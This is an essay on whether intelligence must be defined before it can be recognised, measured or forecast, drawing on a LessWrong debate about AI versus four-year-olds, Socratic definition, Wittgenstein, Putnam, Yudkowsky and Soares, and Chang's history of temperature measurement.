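# "Smarter than a four-year-old": whether intelligence must be defined before it can be recognised, measured or forecast

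## The question and the concepts it needs

People often describe how capable an AI system is by saying that it is, or isn't even, smarter than a four-year-old. The standard reply is that the claim means nothing until somebody defines intelligence. Philosophers have argued since Socrates over whether a definition has to come first. In ordinary life the demand looks too strong, since parents and teachers judge every day which child is quicker, and few of them could define what they are judging. Yet two people who disagree about a machine can talk past each other for years because neither has said what would count as intelligence. So the reply may be right about only some uses of the phrase.

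### A question on LessWrong

In spring 2026, two writers on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in the risks of AI, were looking for something to bet on. One, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, doubts that large language models (AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it) understand much. The other asked him what he would be surprised to see an AI do in the next year and a half. He answered that he would be surprised if an AI killed everyone, which he put at odds of something like 1 in 100 or 200, or if one generated interesting new concepts on a par with humans.

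The questioner wanted to clarify what "interesting novel concept" meant, and also asked about something Benson-Tilsen had written earlier. Benson-Tilsen had guessed that almost all children already have almost all of "the intelligence juice", and that adults fail to appreciate how much a child does in constructing its world. The questioner asked what would make him say that an AI "was in fact as smart as a four year old". The answer would matter, the questioner explained, because if four-year-olds have nearly everything, a machine that matches them has nearly everything too, and "the end is nigh". If a machine matches them and nothing dramatic follows, then children did not have nearly everything.

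Benson-Tilsen thought the question was good but hard. From the outside, what a small child does looks like a string of fairly easy tasks, but it is hard in the ways that it is not "a task". As a concrete answer, he offered "very sample efficient learning", which means learning a great deal from few examples.

Another comment in the thread gave the example of children turning a pidgin into a creole. *Can language models develop a creole?* (2025) describes a pidgin as a contact language with a simplified grammar and no native speakers, which arises between groups who cannot understand each other. It becomes a creole once it has a full vocabulary and grammar and is a community's first language. The comment attributed much of this change to the flexibility of young brains during the years when children learn language, though linguists dispute how much children contribute. The example is attractive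 because the children end up with more grammar than they heard, but it is hard to use as a test. Nobody knows the right answer in advance, so it is unclear what to reward a machine for. A creole also develops across a whole community over years, so it is hard to say what any one four-year-old contributed.

Someone in the thread also predicted that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, would fail at this, since it failed even at basic exercises in Classical Greek. The LessWrong post *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, which is probably about the same Greek homework, reports that the next version, Opus 4.7, got the exercise right at the first attempt after everything else had failed. Passing or failing a Greek exercise is weak evidence about whether a model could creolise a pidgin.

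Benson-Tilsen made the original remark about children in reply to Raymond Arnold, whose side of the conversation appears in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*. Arnold thought that creativity is mostly a matter of combining concepts, that really smart people do it faster and with better building blocks, and that current models have basically all the tools of a moderately smart person. Benson-Tilsen answered that differences between people reveal less about what is important in human intelligence. This matters for the phrase "smarter than a four-year-old" because "smart" usually refers to those differences. In that usual sense a professor is far smarter than a four-year-old, although the two have nearly the same amount of intelligence in Benson-Tilsen's sense.

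### Recognising, measuring and forecasting

Benson-Tilsen used the word "smart" to report something he thinks he recognises, whereas the questioner wanted to use it in a prediction that people could bet on.

Recognising intelligence means judging that something in front of you has it, or has more of it than something else. To do this, people mostly need shared examples. Philosophers call an example a paradigm case of a concept if competent speakers agree that the concept applies to it, whatever the definition turns out to be. A child who works out how to reach the biscuits by moving a chair is a fair paradigm case of intelligence. Measuring intelligence also requires a procedure that other people can repeat and a way of turning the results into a grade or a number. Forecasting requires a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true, because the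 forecaster is predicting a judgement that someone will make later about a system nobody has seen yet.

Benson-Tilsen resents having to supply such rules. He argues that people constantly and rightly rely on judgements that would never satisfy a betting market, as when a court infers intent in a criminal case or a person decides that something is interesting or worth doing. He thinks he should be able to say that "you can tell that these AIs don't understand stuff" and have a conversation about that. He seems right about recognition, but the court is a weaker example than he needs. Criminal law does define intent, often at length, though it has no procedure for applying the definition without anyone's judgement. It also has a jury, whose verdict both sides have to accept. In the dispute about AI, some people looking at the same systems cannot "tell" what he can, and no one has a jury's authority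 to settle the disagreement. When Benson-Tilsen did offer predictions to his critics, Ryan Greenblatt replied that they did not feel very operationalised, meaning that an outsider could not easily check them.

A forecaster also has to decide what counts as one ability before tracking a trend in it. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of search engines. Someone who treated everything computers do as one ability would have seen a huge leap when search arrived, since a machine that couldn't produce a poem the day before could now bring up a very good one with a few keystrokes. Nobody reasons that way about search engines, because everyone knows a person wrote the poem. It is much harder to know which of a language model's abilities belong together.

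### Kinds of definition

The demand to "define intelligence" can be a demand for at least three things.

A dictionary definition reports how people use a word. It might define intelligence as the ability to learn, understand and reason. This helps someone who does not know the word, but it does almost nothing to help two people who know it settle whether a machine is intelligent, because they will then disagree about what counts as understanding.

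An operational definition defines a concept by a procedure for testing or measuring it. People who share no theory can still apply it and get the same answer, but something can pass the test without having the property the test was meant to detect. One of Benson-Tilsen's own criteria has both this advantage and this weakness. He said he would be impressed by a system that performs at the level of current language models after training on 300 times less data. He then described how someone might cheat by training a smaller model on the internal activity of an existing large model and announcing that it needed very little "data". The builder would say that the system met the criterion, Benson-Tilsen would say that it was obviously beside the point, and the builder would accuse him of moving the goalposts.

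Writing the procedure down can still be useful. Benson-Tilsen once suggested training a model on text with every mention of angular momentum removed, then seeing whether it could pick up the idea from examples. When somebody took the proposal seriously, he looked into the history and decided that it was underspecified. He could not readily say whether the experimenter should also remove the cross product, an operation on vectors that physicists now use to write angular momentum, although they had studied angular momentum in detail well before anyone worked explicitly with cross products. He learned from trying to specify the test that a "novel concept" is larger and more diffuse than he had assumed.

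The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the remaining kind explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). An explication replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that can be used in its place for most purposes. Carnap said the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws) and, as far as the other three allow, simple. His example was "fish", which in older everyday use included whales because they live in the sea. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales, because far more generalisations hold for the animals that remain. An explication can therefore depart from ordinary usage in some cases, and it is better or worse for a purpose rather than true or false. Someone who offers an explication of intelligence should say what it is useful for, and should expect it to exclude some things that people ordinarily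 call intelligent.

### What the phrase leaves open

Carnap also divided concepts into three kinds. A classificatory concept, such as "warm", sorts things into those that fall under it and those that do not. A comparative concept, such as "warmer than", ranks things without giving them numbers. A quantitative concept, such as temperature, assigns numbers. A comparative concept can be sound before the corresponding quantitative one exists, so saying that one thing is "smarter than" another does not commit the speaker to a numerical measure of intelligence.

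"Smarter than a four-year-old" compares something with a standard object, as "harder than quartz" does. A mineralogist who calls a stone harder than quartz means that it will scratch quartz, and can check this by trying, without a deeper account of hardness. This works because pieces of quartz are much alike and there is one scratch test. Four-year-olds differ a great deal, and a child just past her fourth birthday differs from the same child eleven months later, so the speaker could mean an average child, a bright one, or nearly any child of that age. The phrase also names no tasks, so a program that answers examination questions but cannot tell when a playmate is upset will look brilliant or hopeless depending on who chooses the tasks.

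The phrase "smarter than a four-year-old" also does not separate knowing things from being able to learn them. A large language model knows far more than any small child. Benson-Tilsen's proposal was about learning, where the comparison depends on how much earlier experience is counted. A teenager learns to drive in about thirty hours, while a self-driving car needs vastly more practice. Some people read that gap as a sign that machines lack a major ingredient of human learning. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap 1* points out that the teenager's thirty hours follow roughly two decades of other experience. A four-year-old has had four years of experience, and perhaps whatever evolution put in place before birth should be counted too. Similarly, a model that uses an invented word correctly after reading it once has learned from one example, or from one example plus all the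 text it was trained on. Both ways of counting are valid, but they answer different questions, and the phrase does not specify which question is meant.

### Dominance

This openness matters less when one party dominates another, meaning that it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. An ordinary adult dominates an ordinary four-year-old on nearly any list of mental tasks anyone would draw up, so no one asks for a definition before agreeing that the adult is smarter.

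Now take an invented case, in which a child and a program each attempt three tasks and receive the fraction they get right.

| Task | Child | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Naming things in pictures | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Retelling a short story | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Learning a new game from one demonstration | 0.6 | 0 |

Neither dominates, so saying who is smarter overall requires combining the scores, usually in a weighted average. With equal weights, the child leads by 0.70 to 0.48. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the program leads by 0.81 to 0.77. If the second and third tasks share their weight equally, the program takes the lead when picture-naming has more than about 73 per cent of the total weight. Only the weights differ between these verdicts, and choosing them means making assumptions about what intelligence consists of.

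In general, if one party dominates, every set of positive weights puts it ahead, so people with quite different ideas of intelligence can agree on the ranking. But if each party is ahead on some task, the ranking depends on the weights, and putting nearly all the weight on a task that one party wins will always put that party ahead. Adding more tasks cannot then make either party dominant. Only removing tasks could, and that would need a reason. In this second case, it is fair to ask for a definition of intelligence.

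Dominance also assumes less than a weighted average in another way, because it uses only how the two parties rank on each task. A weighted average needs scores to be comparable across tasks. With equal weights, it treats a gap of 0.1 in naming pictures as equal to a gap of 0.1 in learning games, and it is hard to see what would make them equal. But dominance holds only over the tasks considered, and someone has to choose those. It is an empirical question whether any AI system dominates a four-year-old on the tests that psychologists make for young children.

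### Reliability and validity

Two terms from mental testing help in judging such evidence. Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different judges, agree. Validity is how far a test or judgement measures what it is meant to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, every judge might agree that the small model copied from a large one had met the 300-fold criterion, but that would reveal little about how efficiently the model learns. The opposite concern applies to people who say they can just tell. Their judgement may capture something that no existing test does, but when they disagree about the same system, either at least some of them are wrong or they are judging different things.

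## Socrates' demand for definitions and the replies to it

In Plato's dialogues, his teacher Socrates questions people who confidently use words such as "courage" and "piety". He asks them what courage or piety is, finds fault with each answer, and usually leaves with the question unsettled. People make a similar demand when they say that "smarter than a four-year-old" means nothing until somebody defines intelligence. Philosophers still disagree about how reasonable Socrates' demand was.

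### The demand

In the *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is about to prosecute his own father for murder, because the father let a hired labourer die. His relatives think it impious for a son to do this, but Euthyphro says they are wrong about piety. When Socrates asks him what piety is, Euthyphro answers that it is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer even if it is his father. Socrates objects that many other actions are pious too. He wants to know the one thing that makes them all pious, so that he can use it as a standard to judge whether any action is pious.

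In the *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates whether virtue can be taught. Socrates says he cannot tell because he does not know at all what virtue is, just as someone who had no idea who Meno was could not know whether he was rich or good-looking. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates recalls praising parts of some speeches as fine and condemning others as ugly, when an acquaintance asked how he knew which things were fine if he could not say what the fine was. Socrates had no answer, and left ashamed and angry with himself.

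Scholars call the principle behind these passages the priority of definition. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, separates a part about instances from a part about properties. With both parts in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who does not know what F is cannot know of anything that it is F.
2. Someone who does not know what F is cannot know what F is like (for example, whether people can teach it).
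3. To know what F is, a person must be able to say what all F things share that makes them F.
4. Nobody in the conversation can say this.
5. So nobody in the conversation knows which things are F, or what F is like.

With "intelligence" in place of F, Socrates' argument is nearly the modern reply. But Socrates concludes that the speakers lack knowledge, while those who give the modern reply conclude that the speakers' sentence lacks meaning. The argument does not support this stronger conclusion, because a sentence such as "There is life on Europa" can be meaningful even though nobody knows whether it is true.

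According to Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, an acceptable answer at the third step has to fit all F things and nothing else, and has to explain why they are F. A dictionary entry would not be enough. Benson compares Socrates' question with "What is water?", which chemists answered with H2O. Socrates sometimes finds a definition he accepts. In the *Laches* he defines speed in a few lines, as the power to get a lot done in a little time. He and his companions then spend the rest of the dialogue trying to define courage without success.

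### Geach's charge

In 1966 the British philosopher Peter Geach named this way of thinking "the Socratic fallacy". He thought it had influenced later philosophy more than Plato's theory of Forms. According to Geach, Socrates claimed that nobody knows they are applying a term correctly unless they can give a general criterion for it, and that giving examples is no use for finding a term's meaning.

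Geach answered the first claim by arguing that we know "heaps of things" without being able to define the terms we use to say them. He answered the second by arguing that a set of examples can be more useful than a formal definition. Green (2023), in *The “Socratic Fallacy” and the Priority of Controversy*, gives the example of elementary geometry, where showing someone a few squares and rectangles may teach the difference as well as the definitions would.

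Together the two claims leave no way to begin, because nobody can recognise an F without a definition or reach a definition without first recognising some Fs. Green compares this with people blind from birth who try to work out what redness is from a list of red things. They cannot check whether anything on the list is red.

But Geach thought that discussion sometimes needs definitions. If the parties broadly agree on examples, he wrote, they can look for a criterion that fits them. If they agree on a criterion, they can use it to test an example. If they agree on neither, they don't know whether they mean the same thing by the word, and they will gain something from the discussion only by accident.

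Two people who disagree about whether a language model is smarter than a four-year-old usually agree about many human cases, so by Geach's test they have enough common ground to begin a discussion. However, several criteria fit the human cases about equally well. "Does well in examinations" and "learns quickly from a few examples" pick out many of the same people, but a program that has processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime can meet one criterion and fail the other. Agreement about people may therefore leave the disputants without an agreed way to judge the program.

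### How much Socrates was asking for

Geach's charge holds only if Socrates accepted the principle, and in Geach's sense of "know". According to Wolfsdorf, Gregory Vlastos and John Beversluis denied that Socrates accepted it in the dialogues that show his characteristic cross-examination. The clearest evidence that he did comes from the *Meno* and the *Hippias Major*, which they assigned to a later, transitional stage of Plato's writing. On their reading, Socrates in the earlier dialogues asks for a definition from someone who, like Euthyphro, claims an expert's ability to settle a hard case, and ordinary people can know many ordinary instances without one. Vlastos also pointed out that Socrates occasionally claims moral knowledge, though he often denies having any.

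Wolfsdorf rejects this defence. He finds no change of method between the two groups of dialogues. Scholars have collected thirty-two passages in which Socrates supposedly claims moral knowledge, but Wolfsdorf accepts only five as genuine claims, none of them from the dialogues in which Socrates demands definitions. He also doubts that the ordinary examples are reliable. Most Greeks would have given harming an enemy as an example of justice, yet in the first book of the *Republic* Socrates argues that it is never just to harm anyone.

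The same worry applies to paradigm cases of intelligence. Doing long sums quickly in one's head was once a standard sign of a clever person, but hardly anyone thinks a pocket calculator is clever. Either fast arithmetic was never a good example of intelligence, or it was a good sign of intelligence in a person but is a bad one in a machine.

Unlike Vlastos and Beversluis, Benson accepts that Socrates held the principle in full, and he attributes the misunderstanding to the word "know". He allows that people may know a good deal about courage, in the everyday sense, before they can say what it is. But Socrates was interested in a more demanding kind of knowledge, which requires at least that a person's beliefs about a subject stay consistent under questioning. By Benson's count, Socrates examines twenty-one people with some claim to wisdom in these dialogues, and none of them turns out to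 have it. Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, likewise holds that the supposed fallacy is a harmless consequence of what Plato meant by knowledge.

If Benson and Prior are right, Socrates was not making the mistake Geach accused him of, but his demand is also much less useful for silencing people. A parent who says that one of her children is quicker than the other may know this in the everyday sense. She lacks an expert's understanding of why it is so, but she never claimed to have that.

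Prior, whom Wolfsdorf quotes, also has an answer to the problem of how to begin. People who classify things start with a collection of alleged examples, reasonably confident that at least some are genuine. They look for a criterion, then go back and remove the examples that fail it. Nobody has to know in advance that a particular example is genuine. Zoologists treated "fish" this way when they removed whales from the class. Socrates seldom worked like this. Wolfsdorf counts twenty-five proposed definitions in six dialogues, and Socrates gives several examples and asks what they have in common only once, when discussing courage.

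Green thinks Socrates followed a rule that people who dispute whether something is F should settle it by giving an account of F, but need not give one where nobody disputes it. Thus Socrates calls both cavalrymen and foot soldiers warriors without asking what a warrior is. Green takes the idea of a dispute from the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates remarks that people can settle disagreements about numbers by counting, and disagreements about size or weight by measuring or weighing. He adds that they have no such procedure when they disagree about right and wrong, and so they become enemies.

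Green's reading of Plato, on which only disputed cases call for a definition, fits poorly with the *Hippias Major*. Socrates there reproaches himself for judging some speeches, which does not seem an especially disputed case, and the acquaintance asks how he could know that anyone had done anything at all finely. But Green's rule is more sensible than the general principle, whoever held it. Under the rule, people could say without a definition that an adult is smarter than a four-year-old, but anyone who said the same of a language model would have to explain what they meant by "smarter". The *Euthyphro* passage also mentions a second way to end a dispute, which is to find a measuring procedure that both sides accept. People did this with temperature before they could say what temperature was.

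### Meaning without a definition

If people can use a word competently without a definition, something else must guide them. Twentieth-century philosophers offered several accounts of what that is, and these accounts have different consequences for intelligence.

Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected the assumption that the things a word applies to must have something in common. In sections 66 to 71 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asks the reader to look at what people call games. Many games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it is not trying to beat anyone. Games also differ in how much they depend on skill or luck. He found no feature common to all games, only similarities that overlap and crisscross. He called these family resemblances because the build, eye colour and gait of people in one family overlap in the same way.

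Wittgenstein says that we explain what a game is by describing some games and adding that these and similar things are games. He denies that this is a second-best method for people who lack a definition, which is the opposite of the view of examples that Geach attributes to Socrates. Someone who says that plants covered the ground knows what he is talking about, even if he cannot define "plant". Wittgenstein allows that people can draw a sharp boundary around a word's use for a special purpose, much as someone offering an explication does, but they could use the word before they drew the boundary.

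Family resemblance describes everyday talk about intelligence rather well. People apply the word "intelligent" to a chess player, a quick-witted comedian and a crow that bends a wire into a hook, and it is hard to name one thing that all three have. The phrase "and similar things" gives less guidance with machines, because people disagree about what counts as similar. One person notices that a language model converses fluently, and another notices that it makes mistakes no child would make. Family resemblance also provides no ranking. Chess and tennis are both games, but it would be odd to ask which is more of a game. Someone could likewise agree that a child and a program are both intelligent without knowing which is smarter.

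Saul Kripke, in lectures in 1970, and Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), thought examples could do more than this. On their view, people can attach a word such as "gold" to a kind of stuff by pointing at samples and meaning whatever has the same nature, even before anyone knows what that nature is. Putnam imagined a piece of metal that passed every test available to Archimedes but had a different composition from the samples. Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold, although nobody at the time could have corrected him. So there was a real definition to look for, as Socrates supposed, but people could talk about gold and recognise most of it for thousands of years before chemists found that definition.

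If the word "intelligence" works like "gold", people have fixed its meaning by pointing at clever people, and research might one day discover whether an AI system has the same thing. But this works only if the samples share one underlying nature. Putnam noted that "jade" turned out to apply to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. "Intelligence" may likewise apply to two or more different things, if remembering, planning and learning from a demonstration rest on largely separate mechanisms. Even if clever people share a single mechanism, somebody would still have to decide how similar a machine's must be. A computer could carry out the same computation as a brain in different materials, or it could reach the same answers by a different method. Pointing at clever people does not settle which of these would count as the same nature.

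Friedrich Waismann, who had worked closely with Wittgenstein, argued in *Verifiability* (1945) that no definition can provide for everything that might turn up. "Cat" seems perfectly clear until we imagine an animal that looks like a cat but grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. He also imagined a being that looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only a hand's span tall. Earlier use of "man" does not settle what to call it, because no speaker ever had to decide. Waismann called this openness to unforeseen cases "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness. We can make "heap" less vague by fixing a number of grains, but a concept that applies to things in the world keeps some open texture however carefully we define it.

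Waismann's account seems to fit the dispute about AI best. In people, the abilities that we call intelligence tend to occur together. Someone who can explain contract law can nearly always follow a children's story and learn a simple card game, so speakers have never had to decide which of these abilities the word depends on. A program that could explain contract law but do neither of the other two would be a new case, like the tiny man. There may then be no fact yet about whether it is smarter than a four-year-old, and people will have to choose how to extend the word.

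That does not justify the demand to define first, because a definition written before such programs existed would probably not have provided for them. Benson-Tilsen's 300-fold criterion has this kind of gap, because a small copy of a larger model could meet it.

### Fire before chemistry

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds machines much smarter than people, those machines will kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, on a page entitled *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they respond to the question of what "smarter" means by comparing intelligence with fire. Someone caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry. Likewise, if machines convert the surface of the Earth into their own infrastructure, people will die whether or not anyone has a precise definition of intelligence.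 Yudkowsky and Soares add that humans made fire before they understood combustion, so engineers could also build intelligent machines without understanding intelligence.

They recommend treating "intelligence" as the label for a natural phenomenon that people have observed but do not yet understand well. They point out that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none, and that the difference has something to do with brains.

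*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* argues that a single regular pattern lies behind intelligence. Fire burned in similar ways in many places, which hinted that there was something to understand. Similarly, more or less the same genes that let human brains chip handaxes later produced brains that invented nuclear reactors, whereas bees' brains are specialised for hives and cannot also build dams. The page concedes that if neuroscientists had found a separate brain area for every human task, there would be reason to suspect that intelligence has no deep principles.

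This is close to Kripke and Putnam's account of "gold", and it answers the first step of the Socratic argument well. People recognised fires, warned each other about them and put them out with no theory of combustion or a false one. The evidence about handaxes and reactors also gives some reason to think that human achievements have a common source. But that evidence is about human brains, so it doesn't show whether a program that passes the same examination as a person does so by the same means.

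Fire is also a less simple example than it looks. Someone who pointed to a hearth, a burning forest and the sun as samples of fire would have picked out two different processes, since the sun shines by nuclear fusion. Rusting, which nobody would have called fire, turned out to be chemically related to burning. People who knew no chemistry were right about the hearth and the forest, but could not have settled the cases of the sun and rust by looking more closely. AI systems are a disputed case for "intelligence" in much the same way.

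Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this difficulty by assigning the label "intelligence" to capabilities, whatever internal processes produce them. They say that if an AI did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists, people might protest that it was not truly intelligent, and on some definitions they would be right, but the effect on the world would still be enormous. That seems correct, but it uses a different account of the word from the one the comparison with fire suggests. On that account, "intelligence" refers to whatever process lies behind human achievements, so a machine could match all of them and still lack it, as pyrite can look like gold without being gold. If the word refers to capabilities instead, a machine that has the capabilities is intelligent, and a warning about danger needs only this second account.

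One critic on LessWrong thinks the claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's book are empty. The critic asks what people mean when they say that computers will be intelligent, and argues that anyone can announce that teleportation is coming soon, but nobody should be interested without evidence. The critic notes that Yudkowsky and Soares call our knowledge of how intelligence works "dismal" and admit that present machines fall short, yet still insist that smart machines are coming. The critic adds that much of the book would read just as well with "goblins" in place of "AIs". Yudkowsky and Soares do describe intelligence, as predicting the world and steering it. The critic replies that this more or less means the ability to do what computers do, which makes the claim that computers will be intelligent a tautology.

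The teleportation example does not support the charge of emptiness, because everyone understands the claim that teleportation will arrive soon. There is just no reason to believe it. The charge of tautology also fails. Yudkowsky and Soares judge o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, to be less intelligent than ordinary people, which they could not do if every computer were intelligent by definition.

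The critic has a stronger case in asking for evidence. Chess and protein structure prediction have clear goals and well-defined data. Scientific discovery often has neither, so success at the first two does not by itself show that machines will succeed at the third. The forest fire example shows that something can be dangerous before anyone defines it, but finding out whether dangerous machines are on the way requires evidence about the machines themselves.

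The supplement also takes up the objection that intelligence is really many skills. In *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a composer whose sister writes better novels than he does. It is not obvious which of them is smarter. But if he is better at one thing and she is better at two thousand, they think it becomes silly to insist that the two are equally smart. She does not dominate him, since he is still ahead at one skill, but only an extreme weighting would favour him. If all the leads are the same size, his one skill must carry more than half of the total weight to put him ahead, which is about a thousand times its share if all 2,001 skills counted equally.

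The calculation depends on how one counts skills, and there is no settled way to do that. Knowing the capitals of the world's countries could count as one skill or nearly two hundred. The choice matters little when comparing a brother and sister, who are so alike that most sensible lists of skills will give similar results, but it matters much more when comparing a child and a program.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who do not claim to have an exact ranking, say that nobody needs to put ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies on one scale to see that AIs are getting better at an ever-wider range of skills, including some of great practical importance. That is a fair answer in a book about danger, but it does not make "smarter than a four-year-old" any clearer. Even fires have no single ranking. A candle flame is hotter than smouldering peat, but peat can burn for months and ruin a landscape, so which fire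 is greater depends on whether one means heat or damage. Chemists worked out what combustion is without settling that question, and a theory of intelligence might likewise not settle whether the child or the program is smarter.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless make a comparison of this kind. They write that o1 knows more than any single human but is still "shallow" in some important sense compared with a twelve-year-old. Many readers will feel they recognise what this means, and it may well have been true of o1, but the comparison with fire doesn't support it. To check it, somebody would have to say which tasks require depth and then give them to o1 and to some twelve-year-olds.

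## Temperature, which was measured before it was defined

People measured temperature for about a century and a half before anyone could satisfactorily say what they were measuring. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, reconstructs how they did it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). If intelligence is like temperature, people could rank a child and a program by intelligence before defining it.

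### From felt warmth to a ranking

The concept of temperature began with the sensations of hot and cold. By about 1600 people had noticed that the fluid in a glass tube moves one way when the surroundings feel warmer and the other way when they feel colder. A device like this without a numerical scale is called a thermoscope. It supports only a comparative concept of temperature, because it can show that one bath is warmer than another, or that a bath is as warm as it was an hour ago, but not how large a difference is.

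At first, people trusted thermoscopes only because the readings matched what they felt, but they soon came to trust them more than their sense of touch. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang explains why with an old experiment. Someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold water for a while, then puts both into a bowl of lukewarm water. The water feels cold to the hand that was in hot water and warm to the other. A thermoscope gives one reading for the whole bowl, so people concluded that their sense of touch was unreliable.

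That conclusion assumes that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value, and thinks neither logic nor experience can prove it. Someone could have insisted that warmth is simply what a hand feels, but would then have had to accept that the same water was both warm and cold.

People first trusted the instrument because it matched their sensations, yet they could later use it to correct those sensations. Chang argues that a new standard must agree with the old one well enough, but need not agree everywhere. If the fluid had moved at random when people felt warmer, nobody would have kept the instrument. Because it nearly always moved the right way, people could trust it over their hands in the few cases where the two disagreed.

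### The search for fixed points

To put numbers on a thermoscope, its maker needs fixed points, which are things that are always at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by a private standard. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, lists several proposed fixed points, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still.

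Boiling water was a better candidate, but its temperature was less steady than people hoped. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s with two boiling points marked on it, one at about 204°F, where water "begins to boyle", and one at 212°F, where it "boyles vehemently". George Adams, instrument-maker to King George III, made the thermometer, so poor workmanship is an unlikely explanation. In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee to settle the matter.

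One of its members, Jean-André De Luc, had already tried to settle it by first defining exactly what boiling was, as University of Cambridge's *De Luc's work on boiling* describes. He decided that water truly boils when the layer touching the heat source has taken up all the heat it can hold and turns to vapour. Dissolved air made water bubble before it reached that point, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out, rarely putting it down. The airless water reached 112.2°C and then exploded into vapour instead of boiling in the ordinary way. Ordinary water never met his definition, and by the end he no longer knew what true boiling was.

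The committee got round the problem by putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. This gave a steady reading, although Chang notes that nobody agreed on why. Sixty-five years later, François Marcet confirmed that steam stays within a few tenths of a degree of 100°C even when the water beneath it is above 105°C. Around 1880, John Aitken found that steam can cool below 100°C without condensing if the air contains no dust. None of the committee's members had thought of dust, but their method had worked for a century partly because air on Earth is nearly always dusty.

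Investigators used thermometers marked on the assumption that water always boils at the same temperature, and discovered with them that it does not. When Chang repeated some of the experiments, he found differences of about 3°C between metal, glass and ceramic vessels. Such differences can be discovered without relying on the numbers on the scale, because if the mercury stands higher in water boiling in a glass vessel than in a metal one, the two are at different temperatures.

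### The problem of nomic measurement

Once a maker has marked 0 for melting ice and 100 for steam, the obvious next step is to divide the space between them into a hundred equal parts. Thermometers made this way with different fluids gave different readings in the same baths, as the NYU notes show:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
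| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at the two ends only because their makers calibrated them to. They also put the five baths in the same order, but the middle bath reads halfway between ice and steam on the mercury thermometer and only about a quarter of the way on the water thermometer.

To find out which fluid expands evenly, someone would have to plot each fluid's volume against the real temperature, which requires a thermometer they already trust. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws"). We infer a quantity we cannot observe directly, X (here temperature), from one we can, Y (here the height of a fluid), using a law X = f(Y). To test the law, we would need values of both X and Y, but the law is our only way of getting values of X.

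De Luc tested thermometers by mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points. He expected the mixture to end up halfway between them, at 40 on his scale, which had 80 degrees between the two points. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he declared mercury the best. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton thought the true temperature of such mixtures was higher than De Luc's figure, and René-Just Haüy thought it was lower, each relying on a different version of the theory that heat is a fluid. Measuring how much heat water takes up per degree would have settled the dispute, but that also requires a trusted thermometer.

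Chang says he was completely stuck at this point himself, and that his answer was what he calls epistemic iteration. Investigators begin with a standard they cannot prove correct, use it to learn more about the subject, and then use what they have learned to correct the standard. The NYU notes on his later chapters give an example. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel he mixed them in warmed or cooled the result. The vessel would have no effect if it started at the mixture's own temperature, which was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel at a guessed temperature, mixing the fluids, measuring the result, and repeating with the vessel at the measured temperature.

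Suppose that the fluids alone would settle at 60 degrees, and that the vessel's starting temperature counts for a tenth of the result. If the vessel starts at 50, the mixture settles at 59. Starting the vessel at 59 gives 59.9, and starting it at 59.9 gives 59.99. The procedure approaches the right answer even though the first guess was wrong, and the experimenter can see the corrections getting smaller.

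Chang says on The HPS Podcast that iteration can reach a dead end, as alchemy did, and that people must then start again from somewhere else. In a successful case he looks for convergence, meaning that successive versions become stable enough for other work to build on them.

### Regnault and Kelvin

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers using almost no theory of heat, by testing whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another. He called this property comparability. Mercury thermometers disagreed at high temperatures because the glass expands too, and different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, up to about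 340°C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

Regnault's test checked reliability, but it left open whether all air thermometers were wrong in the same way. Chang points out that two kinds of thermometer could each have passed and still disagreed with each other. Something like this was a real possibility, since a thermometer filled with another gas read almost 3 degrees lower than the air thermometer at around 320 degrees. Regnault had good evidence against mercury at high temperatures and a reasonable substitute for it.

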